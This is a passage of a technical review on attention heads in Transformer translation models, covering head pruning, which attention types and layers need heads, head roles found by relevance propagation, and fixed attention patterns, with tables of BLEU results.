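The deep model was harder to train. Training failed with ordinary starting weights and succeeded only with Admin, a method that adjusts the starting weights to suit deep networks. Training also ran at about half the speed. This supports the view that placing heads side by side makes training easier, but it doesn't show that a model needs few heads, since both versions have 144. The deep model also has eight times as many feed-forward networks in sequence, which may explain some of the gain.

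A later study, *Leaner Transformers* (Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey, 2025), did the opposite, adding heads and removing layers. A small GPT-2 language model with 4 layers of 16 heads reached a lower prediction error on children's stories than one with 12 layers of 12 heads (2.41 against 2.47) and had 28% fewer weights. A version of BERT with 10 layers of 24 heads matched one with 16 layers of 12 heads. The study did not test translation.

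Saratchandran and colleagues also think that heads make training easier, and they propose a mechanism. Gradient-based training works better when a matrix has a low condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This ratio is 1 if the matrix stretches vectors equally in all directions. For a matrix of random numbers with $N$ rows, one per token, and $D$ columns, where $D$ is the combined width of all the heads and is larger than $N$, the condition number is approximately

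$$\kappa\approx\frac{\sqrt{D}+\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{D}-\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 tokens and heads of width 64, the formula gives about 4.3 for four heads and about 1.9 for sixteen. Measurements on trained image models showed the same trend. But the formula depends only on the combined width of the heads, so it can't explain why one head of width 512 did worse than eight of width 64 in the 2017 test. Adding heads of a fixed width also adds weights, and the extra weights alone could improve a model.

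Adler offers a reason for multiple heads that has nothing to do with training. A vector of 512 numbers can't give each of 30,000 tokens a direction of its own, so the tokens' vectors overlap. If one head has to store many relations between tokens, such as which word each word should attend to, the relations interfere with each other. Dividing them among several heads leaves fewer in each and reduces the interference, even when every token has only one target. For a layer to recover $m'$ relations among $m$ items, Adler proves that the combined key length $D_K$ of its heads must grow at least in proportion to

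$$\frac{m'}{d_{\mathrm{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the length of the token vectors. No training method can get around this limit. Heads also can't be arbitrarily small, because short keys are hard to tell apart. This fits Shazeer's results, in which two or four heads used a combined key length of 128 slightly better than one or eight did.

Adler suggests that the models in the pruning experiments have more capacity than they need. If so, a model trained with fewer heads should lose little until its capacity falls below what it needs. In Adler's single-layer experiments, performance changes sharply at that point. Translation quality declines more gradually in Behnke and Heafield's experiments, from 30.4 with eight heads per sub-layer to 29.8 with four and 29.5 with two. One possible reason is that a translation model has many attention sub-layers, which may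 run short of capacity at different numbers of heads.

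## Which kind of attention can least afford to lose heads?

BLEU falls most when heads are removed from decoder-encoder attention, especially in the last decoder layers. When Michel and colleagues cut their model's last decoder-encoder attention layer to one head without retraining, it ruined the translations, while the same cut in most self-attention layers lowered BLEU by well under a point. Results differ on which heads are easiest to remove. In most studies, pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first, but after heavy pruning Behnke and Heafield's Turkish–English model had more encoder self-attention heads left than decoder self-attention and decoder-encoder heads combined.

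### One head per layer

The large English–French model has 18 attention sub-layers with 16 heads each. Michel and colleagues masked all but one head in one sub-layer at a time, leaving the other 17 sub-layers complete. They tried keeping each of the 16 heads and reported the best result. The first number in each table cell is the change in BLEU on newstest2013, the test set they also used to pick the head. The second is the change with the same head on newstest2014, a separate test set.

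| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Decoder-encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 / −1.96 | −0.03 / +0.03 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
| 2 | −0.16 / −0.57 | +0.12 / −0.13 | +0.06 / +0.09 |
| 3 | +0.12 / −0.45 | +0.18 / 0.00 | +0.05 / −0.42 |
| 4 | −0.15 / −0.30 | +0.17 / −0.31 | −0.24 / −0.60 |
| 5 | +0.02 / −0.32 | −0.04 / −0.66 | −1.55 / −2.75 |
| 6 | −0.36 / −0.67 | +0.24 / −0.03 | −13.56 / −18.89 |

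The first numbers are too favourable because the best of 16 heads was picked and scored on the same test set, so part of its lead is due to chance. On newstest2014, 16 of the 18 results are worse, but half of the sub-layers could still be reduced to one head without a significant change in BLEU.

On newstest2014, the average loss was 0.7 BLEU points for an encoder layer and 0.2 for a layer of decoder self-attention. The first four layers of decoder-encoder attention also lost only 0.2 on average, so this kind of attention is sensitive to losing heads because of its last two layers. This is probably because the decoder chooses a word straight after layer 6. A higher layer can retrieve information from the source sentence that a lower one missed, but no layer follows the last one to do the same.

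Michel and colleagues repeated their gradual pruning on each kind of attention separately, with 96 heads in each. BLEU collapsed once they had pruned more than 60% of the decoder-encoder heads. When they pruned either kind of self-attention instead, the model still scored around 30 with only 20% of those heads left, about 6 points below its score with no heads pruned.

The last layer alone might cause much of that collapse. Michel and colleagues' importance score gives every layer the same overall weight, so pruning by it does little to spare the layer that matters most. If pruning removes heads evenly from all six layers, the last one has only six or seven of its 16 heads left when 60% are gone. Pruning only the first four layers would show whether decoder-encoder attention is fragile as a whole, but Michel and colleagues do not report such a test.

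### Switching off whole sub-layers

In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) masked entire sub-layers, including feed-forward networks, in base English–German and English–French models. They masked one sub-layer at a time, without retraining. Decoder self-attention mattered least. The most important attention sub-layers were the lowest ones in the encoder and the highest ones in decoder-encoder attention, where Michel and colleagues' table also shows its largest losses.

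A sub-layer's importance score is the BLEU lost when it is removed, capped at 10% of the full model's BLEU. The English–German model scored 27.56, so the cap is about 2.8 points, and a sub-layer whose removal lowers BLEU by 3 points gets the same score as one whose removal lowers it by 14. The scores therefore rank sub-layers by importance but don't show how much worse the worst losses are.

Masking can exaggerate a sub-layer's importance, but Wang and Tu also used a gentler test. They moved each sub-layer's weights part of the way back to their random starting values:

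$$\theta^{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{0}+\alpha\,\theta^{f}$$

Here $\theta^{0}$ are the starting weights and $\theta^{f}$ the trained ones. The score is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model loses less than 0.5 BLEU points. A score of 0.2 means that a sub-layer's weights can be moved 80% of the way back to their starting values within that limit, while a score near 1 means that they must stay close to their trained values. This measure ranked the attention sub-layers in much the same order as masking did.

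The order also held with other random starting weights, with 12 layers instead of six, and with vectors twice as long. The number of important sub-layers was less stable, rising as Wang and Tu increased the English–French training data from 5 to 20 million sentence pairs. It fell with heavier dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. In all these models, the lowest encoder self-attention and the highest decoder-encoder attention remained important.

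Wang and Tu then masked several sub-layers at once. They could mask three or four without lowering BLEU, and the seven least important sub-layers were all in the decoder. An English–German model trained from scratch without those seven scored 27.60, slightly above the full model, while the English–French one scored 40.40, compared with 40.75 for the full model. Both did better than ordinary models of the same size with a four-layer decoder, which scored 27.31 and 40.12.

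BLEU shows only the end result. Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, measured what each decoder layer contributes to choosing the next word. They trained a simple linear map from a layer's output to the model's own word classifier, gave the decoder the correct previous words, and counted how often the right next word came out on top. Then they let the layer skip one of its two kinds of attention. These are the results for a base English–German model, in percentage points:

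| Decoder layer | Accuracy | Loss without self-attention | Loss without decoder-encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 15.6 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 66.1 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 70.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

In the first three layers, attention to the source sentence and attention to the previous target words are about equally useful. In layers 5 and 6, losing attention to the source sentence hurts translation nearly three times as much as losing attention to the previous target words. A Czech–English model showed an even larger gap in those two layers.

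The loss of 1.8 points in layer 6 looks small beside the 13.56 BLEU points that Michel and colleagues' model lost with one head still in that layer. This is probably partly because the test with the smaller loss always supplied the correct previous words, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. A model that translates freely has to continue from its own mistakes. The linear map may also correct some of the disturbance. In each study, the source sentence matters most in the upper decoder, but the most important layer differs.

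### Heads that survive retraining

Encoder heads are easier to replace than masking suggests when the other weights continue training. The next table shows how many of the 48 heads of each kind remained in the two models that Voita and colleagues pruned with learned gates and in the Turkish–English model that Behnke and Heafield pruned early in training.

| Model | Heads kept, of 144 | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Decoder-encoder attention |
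|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, news | 75 | 14 | 31 | 30 |
| Voita and colleagues, news | 58 | 12 | 21 | 25 |
| Voita and colleagues, news | 36 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Voita and colleagues, news | 26 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | 104 | 27 | 31 | 46 |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | 61 | 13 | 17 | 31 |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | 28 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Behnke and Heafield | 72 | 34 | 19 | 19 |
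| Behnke and Heafield | 56 | 30 | 12 | 14 |
| Behnke and Heafield | 40 | 23 | 7 | 10 |
| Behnke and Heafield | 24 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

In Voita and colleagues' models, pruning removed encoder heads first. The lightest pruning of the news model removed 34 of them, about twice as many as of either other kind. The lightest pruning of the subtitle model removed only two decoder-encoder heads. Decoder self-attention kept nearly as many heads as decoder-encoder attention on news, but on subtitles, whose sentences are much shorter, the number it kept was closer to the encoder's. Decoder self-attention works mainly as a language model of the target side, and a longer translation gives it more previous words to attend to.

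Li and colleagues found the same preference with differentiable subset pruning. Their German–English model kept far more decoder-encoder heads than heads of the other kinds, and with fewer than 16 of its 72 heads left, it had no encoder self-attention. Such an encoder processes each source token separately, so in "The cat sleeps" the vector for "sleeps" contains nothing about the cat, and the decoder has to combine the two. The model with 12 heads still scored only 1.8 BLEU points below the full one. Losing every encoder head accounts for at most that much, since dozens of decoder heads were removed too.

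In Hsu and colleagues' English–German model, too, nearly all the heads removed came from the encoder, and the single decoder layer lost only one decoder-encoder head.

These results seem to conflict with the masking experiments, in which encoder self-attention mattered more than decoder self-attention. Retraining probably explains the difference. In a fixed model, all the decoder layers read the encoder's output, so masking encoder heads affects the whole decoder. During retraining, the rest of the encoder can learn to compensate, as it did in Voita and colleagues' encoder-only experiments even with a frozen decoder.

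### Why one model kept its encoder heads

Behnke and Heafield also retrained their model, but it lost decoder heads faster than encoder heads. After they removed 72% of all heads, with almost no loss in BLEU, 23 encoder heads remained, but only 10 decoder-encoder heads and 7 decoder self-attention heads.

The most obvious possible explanation is the ranking method. Learned gates weigh each head by its effect on the translation loss, while confidence measures only how sharply a head focuses. Voita and colleagues found a link between confidence and importance, but they were comparing encoder self-attention heads within a single layer, and even there the most important head of the first layer had low confidence. Their finding doesn't justify ranking encoder heads against decoder-encoder heads by confidence.

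It can be useful for a decoder-encoder head to spread its attention. The Turkish word "evlerimizden" means "from our houses", and a translation model may split it into four pieces. A head that attends equally to all four has a confidence of 0.25, while an encoder head that always attends to the previous token may have a confidence above 0.8.

Rugina and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. In their German–English model, the average pattern of encoder self-attention was sharp, and that of decoder-encoder attention was diffuse. However, they averaged over heads, layers and sentences, which can make a confident head look diffuse. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the third source token in one sentence and on the fifth in another, its confidence is 0.9, but no position in the average pattern gets more than 0.5. Averaging over sentences doesn't blur heads that attend to neighbouring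 tokens, because their target is always the same distance away.

The confidence measure also favors decoder self-attention, which should have protected those heads from removal. A decoder position can attend only to earlier tokens, and there are few of these near the start of a sentence, so the largest weight is bound to be high. Over ten positions, a decoder head that spreads its attention evenly has an average confidence of $(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{10})/10\approx0.29$, compared with 0.1 for an encoder head that does the same over ten tokens. The decoder self-attention heads were still removed fastest.

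Behnke and Heafield's 2021 experiments come close to a direct test because they replaced the confidence ranking with group lasso, a penalty that shrinks whole groups of weights to zero together. Penalising entire heads in an Estonian–English model left six of 48 encoder heads and nine of 16 decoder-encoder heads. Penalising individual rows and columns instead left 29 and 15. Both versions kept a larger share of the decoder-encoder heads, in line with the other studies.

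The Estonian–English model has only two decoder layers, however, and depth could explain the result as well as the ranking does, because each layer does more when there are fewer of them. Behnke and Heafield's 2020 English–German student also has a two-layer decoder, and they pruned only its encoder, partly because "context is not prioritised by our algorithm". In their 2021 paper, they describe this as reluctance to remove anything from so small a decoder. If depth is the explanation, ranking by confidence doesn't always work against decoder-encoder heads, and may do so only in deeper decoders. But depth alone can't explain the disagreement with Voita and colleagues, because both teams' full-sized models have six decoder layers.

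Sentence length is a poor explanation, because Voita and colleagues' two data sets differ threefold in sentence length, and in both the encoder lost the most heads and decoder-encoder attention kept the most in nearly every case. Behnke and Heafield tested on news, as Voita and colleagues did with one of their models.

The language pair is harder to rule out. Estonian, like Turkish, expresses much of its grammar through suffixes, and the Estonian–English model lost 42 of its 48 encoder heads, so a source language with many suffixes doesn't by itself require many encoder heads. But Turkish usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence, which may require more processing in the encoder before an English translation can begin. The Turkish–English model was also trained on only a million sentence pairs. Wang and Tu's results suggest that a model trained on so little data should have more components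 it can do without, which might be why it could lose so many decoder heads with so little loss in BLEU.

Confidence remains the most likely cause, but nobody has isolated it. Pruning the same Turkish–English model with learned gates would do so.

### Which layers keep their heads

The studies agree better on where in the decoder the heads survive than on how many. This is how many heads each layer of the Turkish–English model kept, out of eight, after it had lost 50% and then 72% of all its heads:

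| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Decoder-encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 → 4 | 8 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 3 | 4 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| 4 | 6 → 5 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 2 |
| 5 | 7 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 6 → 2 |
| 6 | 8 → 6 | 1 → 0 | 7 → 3 |

The decoder self-attention heads that survive pruning are mostly in the lower layers, and the surviving decoder-encoder heads are mostly in the upper layers. Voita and colleagues found this pattern on both news and subtitles. They conclude that the lower decoder layers mostly model the target language and that the upper ones mostly draw on the source sentence. Pruning by learned gates and pruning by confidence leave different totals but the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a by-product of either method. The pattern also appears with group lasso. The Estonian–English model kept two decoder-encoder heads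 in its first decoder layer and seven in its second. In a Spanish–English model with six decoder layers, Behnke and Heafield found that decoder-encoder attention lost fewer connections with each successive layer.

Even the last decoder-encoder layer can work with very few heads if the model is retrained. The Turkish–English model with 24 heads had four decoder-encoder heads in all, one of them in the last layer, and lost 0.7 BLEU points. When Budhraja and colleagues left one head in every sub-layer and retrained, their models lost 1.0 to 1.6 points. The 13.56-point loss that Michel and colleagues measured therefore shows how heavily one set of trained weights depended on the other 15 heads in that layer, not how many heads the layer needs.

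Studies disagree about which encoder layers most need their heads. Masking does the most damage in the first layer, where leaving only one head lowered BLEU by up to 1.96 points in Michel and colleagues' model. Pruning with retraining tends to keep more heads in later layers. The Turkish–English model kept the most heads in layer 6 and the fewest in layer 2, and Hsu and colleagues' pruned model with decoder self-attention relied more on the deeper part of its 12-layer encoder. When Behnke and Heafield cut their English–German student to six encoder heads, the first two layers had none and the last had three. Later layers probably depend on the first layer's heads only because they were trained with them, and can adjust to losing them if training continues.

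The placement of encoder heads may not matter much. Behnke and Heafield entered two versions of the student in a 2020 translation-speed competition, each with 12 encoder heads. One had two heads in each of its six layers, and the other had 2, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4. On the 2019 test set, the even layout scored 41.4 and the uneven one 41.1 when run on a CPU. On a GPU, the even layout scored 41.0 and the uneven one 41.4.

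## What do the surviving heads do, and could fixed patterns replace them?

Many of the most important encoder heads in a translation model do simple jobs, such as attending to the previous or the next token. Voita and colleagues found this in 2019 by estimating how much each head influenced the translations, checking what the influential heads attended to, and seeing which jobs remained after pruning. In 2020, two other teams built attention to neighbouring tokens into their models as fixed patterns. BLEU changed little, so a translation model doesn't need to learn this job from data, though it still needs heads that do it.

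### Tracing a prediction back to the heads

Voita and colleagues ranked encoder heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that researchers first used to find which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. It starts from the model's raw score for the word it has chosen and divides this score among the neurons in the layer below, then among those in the next layer down, and so on. The total must stay the same at every layer, which is the method's conservation rule:

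$$f=\sum_d R_d^{(l+1)}=\sum_d R_d^{(l)}$$

Here $f$ is the word's score and $R_d^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$. Each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what the neurons below contributed to it. If neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of the neurons below, the share that goes to neuron $u$ is

$$w_{u\to v}=\frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'}W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and a value of 4, of which 3 came from neuron A and 1 from neuron B. Then A receives a relevance of 6 and B receives 2, which still add up to 8.

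A head's relevance is the summed relevance of its output neurons, divided by the total for all heads in its layer. Voita and colleagues averaged this over every word the model produced on a development set. Because each score is a share of its layer's total, the scores can be used to compare heads within a layer but not across layers.

The shares can become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's value of 1 is the sum of 5 and −4, the two neurons below receive 500% and −400% of its relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) warns that residual connections can produce such values and adds a normalisation step to limit them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that Transformers also need special rules for the products inside attention and for layer normalisation. Voita and colleagues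 had a rule for products but ignored non-linear activation functions, so their relevance scores are estimates.

In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. The heads' confidence broadly matched their relevance, except that the most relevant head in the first layer had low confidence.

### Three roles

Voita and colleagues examined the attention weights of the highest-ranked heads, noticed three recurring patterns, and wrote a test for each. They used their English–Russian subtitle model and models trained to translate English news into Russian, German and French, with 2.5 million sentence pairs per language.

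A positional head puts its largest weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token. In "The cat sleeps", a previous-token head attends from "sleeps" to "cat" and from "cat" to "The". Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8, and these were largely the same heads that relevance propagation ranked highest.

A syntactic head attends to a word with a particular grammatical relation to the current one, such as a verb's object. Voita and colleagues ran a parser, a program that labels grammatical relations, on 50,000 English sentences and counted how often each head's largest weight went to the related word. A head can score well by attending to a fixed position instead of following grammar, because some related words usually stand in the same order, such as an adjective just before its noun. They therefore compared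 each head with a baseline that always picks the most common relative position, and called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher.

These are the accuracies of the best head for each relation in the two English–Russian models, with the positional baseline after the slash:

| Attention from → to | News, % | Subtitles, % |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
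| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The best heads find subjects and objects much more often than the baseline does, but do little or no better on most links with adjectives and adverbs. They track the link between subject and verb better in subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because verbs there have to agree with a wider range of subjects. Several heads often track the same relation, which is one form of redundancy.

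The third role is attending to rare words. In all four models, one head in the first layer did this, and it was by far the most relevant head in that layer. In the subtitle model, it gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of the 500 most common tokens. A head that picked tokens at random would pick the rarest one about 12% of the time in a subtitle of average length. In the news models, with the same exclusion, the head gave its largest weight to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of sentences.

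### Which roles remain after pruning

Voita and colleagues looked for roles mainly in heads that already ranked as important, so it isn't surprising that the important heads had them. Pruning is a more independent test, because the gates are trained only on the translation loss and a penalty for open gates. On subtitles, all the roles were still present after pruning reduced the encoder from 48 heads to 17.

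With fewer heads than that, some took on a second role, such as positional heads that began to track grammatical relations. One head can do several jobs because it computes attention separately for each token. In "The cat chases mice", the same head can link "cat" to its verb and "chases" to its object.

The encoder's weights kept training during pruning, so a surviving head may have taken over its role from a head that the gates removed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of the roles than for the importance of particular heads.

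Voita and colleagues found that positional heads were mostly among the highest-ranked, and pruning removed positional and syntactic heads last. Kadem and Zheng (2026) misreport this result in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of research on attention heads, where they write that Voita and colleagues found positional heads to be "among the least important". They are right that the rare-word head mattered despite its low confidence. They also describe an experiment in which Voita and colleagues removed each of the 48 encoder heads in turn and measured the change in BLEU, but the original paper contains no such experiment.

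### Seven fixed patterns in the encoder

A head that always attends to the previous token uses its query and key matrices to compute nearly the same attention weights for every sentence, so a programmer could set those weights in advance. The head would still have trainable value and output matrices, so it could learn what information to pass on, but not which tokens to attend to.

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann tried this in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020). They trained base Transformers from scratch with seven fixed heads and one ordinary learned head in every encoder layer. The decoder was unchanged. The seven fixed heads attend to:

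1. the current token
2. the previous token
3. the next token
4. all tokens further to the left, with more weight on nearer ones
5. all tokens further to the right, with more weight on nearer ones
6. the whole sentence, with more weight towards the end
7. the whole sentence, with more weight towards the start

The weights in the last four patterns grow with the cube of the position. For the sixth token in a sentence, the fourth pattern gives the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

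The table shows BLEU for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The last column is for a model in which the eighth head is also fixed and always attends to the last token.

| Direction | Sentence pairs | 8 learned heads | 1 learned head only | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.26 | 26.52 | |
| German–English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 32.91 | 33.50 | |
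| English–German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 23.87 | 24.63 | 24.64 |
| German–English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.17 | 30.61 | 30.56 |
| German–English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 30.22 | 32.95 | |
| English–Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 28.67 | 31.05 | 31.45 |
| Vietnamese–English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 25.03 | 29.16 | 28.97 |
| Korean–English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 6.14 | 8.43 | |

With 2.9 million sentence pairs, using seven fixed heads lowered BLEU by about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Removing those seven heads caused a significant drop of 0.8 to 1.2 points. The fixed patterns therefore recovered more than half of the BLEU lost by removing the heads.

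On the small data sets, the fixed patterns raised BLEU by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Raganato and colleagues had expected a benefit because a model trained on few examples has trouble learning even simple patterns, and fixing them means it doesn't have to. They report that fixed patterns don't degrade the results on the largest data set. That is fair for English–German, but German–English lost 0.6 points, and a variant that treats all the pieces of a split word as one token lost 0.9.

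A deep decoder offsets some of the loss from fixed patterns. With a single decoder layer and 2.9 million sentence pairs, the German–English model with fixed patterns scored significantly lower than the fully learned one, by 0.7 BLEU points.

To find out which patterns the trained models relied on, Raganato and colleagues masked one pattern at a time in all six encoder layers, without retraining. These are the changes in BLEU for the models trained on 2.9 million pairs:

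| Masked heads | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −3.05 | −3.26 |
| Next token | −2.08 | −1.36 |
| Further left | −1.42 | −2.85 |
| Further right | −0.47 | −0.66 |
| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 |

Masking any of the other three patterns changed BLEU by 0.3 points or less. The current-token head is probably unnecessary because the residual connection already passes on each token's own vector. The previous-token head is the most important, which is consistent with the high relevance of positional heads in Voita and colleagues' models.

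Removing the learned head from a trained model again lowered BLEU more than training without it. Masking it lowered BLEU by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but models trained with a fixed pattern in its place scored within 0.05 points of those with the learned head.

### Fixed windows in the decoder too

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed every self-attention head in both the encoder and the decoder. Each head attends to a small window with the shape of a normal distribution. The weight from token $i$ to token $j$ is

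$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(j-c_i)^2/2}$$

where the centre $c_i$ is the previous, current or next token. The token at the centre gets a weight of 0.40, its neighbours get 0.24 each, and the tokens two steps away get 0.05. In the encoder, some heads centre on the previous token and the others on the next one. In the decoder, which can't look ahead, they centre on the previous or the current token.

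You et al. then used a fixed pattern for decoder-encoder attention too. The source and the translation differ in length, so they multiplied each target position by the average ratio of source length to target length. For English–Japanese this ratio is about 1.43, so the tenth Japanese token attends to a window around the fourteenth English token. Finally, they removed decoder-encoder attention from every decoder layer except the last, where they used a single learned head, the only learned attention head in the model.

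They trained a new model from scratch for each step:

| Direction | Sentence pairs | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned decoder-encoder head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German–English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English–Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
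| Japanese–English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English–Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian–English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English–German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Replacing all self-attention with fixed patterns changed BLEU by between +0.4 and −1.2 points, with the largest loss on the largest data set. For English–German, BLEU rose by 0.3 with 197,000 sentence pairs but fell by 0.5 with 4.5 million. Raganato et al. also found that fixed patterns helped most when data was scarce. You et al. chose their window positions on the small English–German data set and did not adjust them for the others, so some of the loss on large data sets might be avoidable.

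Fixing decoder-encoder attention as well left BLEU 5 to 10 points below the fully learned model. Scores for translation between English and Japanese fell by almost half in both directions, probably because the two languages order words so differently. A Japanese verb comes at the end of its sentence, so a window at the matching position in the English sentence will often miss the English verb. Decoder-encoder heads need to attend to different positions in different sentences, so no fixed position can replace them.

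A single learned head recovered much of this loss and brought the models to within 1.1 to 3.3 BLEU points of full attention. The gaps were largest on the two largest data sets. When You and colleagues added more learned decoder-encoder heads to the English–Romanian model, spreading them over several layers helped more than putting them all in one.

### Fixing a head compared with removing it

Translation quality depends heavily on the fixed windows, even though they are the same for every sentence. Replacing learned self-attention with these windows changed BLEU by only −0.1 on English–Romanian and +0.3 on the small English–German data set. When models were trained with no self-attention at all, BLEU fell from 33.0 to 27.0 and from 30.0 to 22.8, respectively (You et al.). When decoder-encoder attention had just one learned head, removing the fixed windows cut BLEU from about 30 to 15 on English–Romanian.

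The choice of pattern also matters. You et al. varied the window centres in the lowest and highest layers of the small English–German model. It scored 27.4 BLEU when every window in those layers centred on the previous token, and 30.3 when the encoder used tokens on both sides and the decoder also used the current token. *Synthesizer* (Tay et al., 2020) compared attention weights that depend on the sentence with two kinds that don't. On English–German, the ordinary Transformer scored 27.67. A model that learned one set of attention weights for all sentences scored 27.27, and a model with fixed random attention weights scored 23.89.

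Other parts of the model may compensate for fixed attention. You et al. removed all the feed-forward networks from English–Romanian models with four encoder and four decoder layers. This lowered BLEU by 1.8 points with learned self-attention and by 3.2 points with fixed self-attention, so the feed-forward networks seem to contribute more to translation quality when self-attention is fixed.

All these translation experiments used the fixed patterns from the start of training. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing matters in a small language model. They chose the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least between texts and replaced each head's attention weights with a close fit to their average. Making the replacement between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%. Making it after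 training raised perplexity by 8.2%, because the model's other weights need time to adapt, as they do after pruning.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced attention weights in pretrained language models with their averages. Replacing half of the attention matrices caused little or no loss on six tasks, and replacing all of them lowered performance by 8% on average. The better models lost more performance, which suggests that they relied more on attention that depends on the text.

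Li, Tai and colleagues also compared fixing heads with removing the same heads halfway through training. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.66%, while removing them raised it by 0.81%. For half of the heads, the increases were 2.5% and 3.0%. Passing on information through a fixed pattern is therefore slightly better than passing on none.

Heads that are easy to replace with a fixed pattern are not always the best ones to remove. In a longer training run, Li, Tai and colleagues pruned the 36 heads with the lowest scores on Michel and colleagues' gradient measure, and only about 20 of these were also among the heads whose attention varied least. Pruning by gradient score gave a perplexity of 22.87, slightly better than the 22.92 from fixing the least variable heads and the 23.02 from pruning them. In a translation model, a fixed pattern can replace a previous-token head, but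 masking that head lowers BLEU by about 3 points.

### Where fixed patterns fall short

On English–German news, the gap in BLEU between fixed and learned self-attention was about the same for short and long sentences, even though related words can be farther apart in long ones. One reason is that a stack of small fixed windows covers a wide span. Only the model with fixed decoder-encoder attention fell further behind as sentences grew longer. Raganato and colleagues conclude that long sentences benefit from a learned encoder head, but masking that head lowered BLEU at almost every sentence length, so the drop on long sentences may reflect a general loss of quality.

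More specific tests find damage that BLEU largely misses. In a contrastive test, a model scores a correct translation and a copy with one deliberate error, and it passes if it gives the correct version the higher probability. You and colleagues ran such tests on their larger English–German models:

| Error in the altered translation | All learned, % | Self-attention fixed, % | All fixed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
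| Verb does not agree with its subject | 87.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 |
| "nicht" (not) deleted | 94.0 | 91.4 | 83.2 |
| "kein" (no) deleted | 91.4 | 88.3 | 79.9 |
| "kein" inserted | 94.8 | 96.7 | 98.7 |

The agreement errors became more frequent, relative to the learned model, as the subject and verb got farther apart. Raganato and colleagues found no such effect in their models with six decoder layers. Their decoders kept learned self-attention, which can attend to a distant subject earlier in the translation, and this may explain the difference.

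With fixed attention, the models more often preferred a translation that wrongly omitted "kein", but they also more often rejected one that wrongly included it. They may have favoured translations without "kein", whatever the source sentence required.

Choosing between the senses of a word can also depend on distant context. The German word "Schlange" can mean a snake or a queue, and the clue may be anywhere in the sentence. Raganato and colleagues tested their German–English models on two contrastive sets of such words, ContraWSD and MuCoW. Accuracy is in percent:

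| Encoder heads | ContraWSD, 1 decoder layer | ContraWSD, 6 decoder layers | MuCoW, 1 decoder layer | MuCoW, 6 decoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 80.4 | 83.1 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 79.3 | 83.4 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| 7 fixed, learned head masked | 76.1 | 81.6 | 72.1 | 75.7 |

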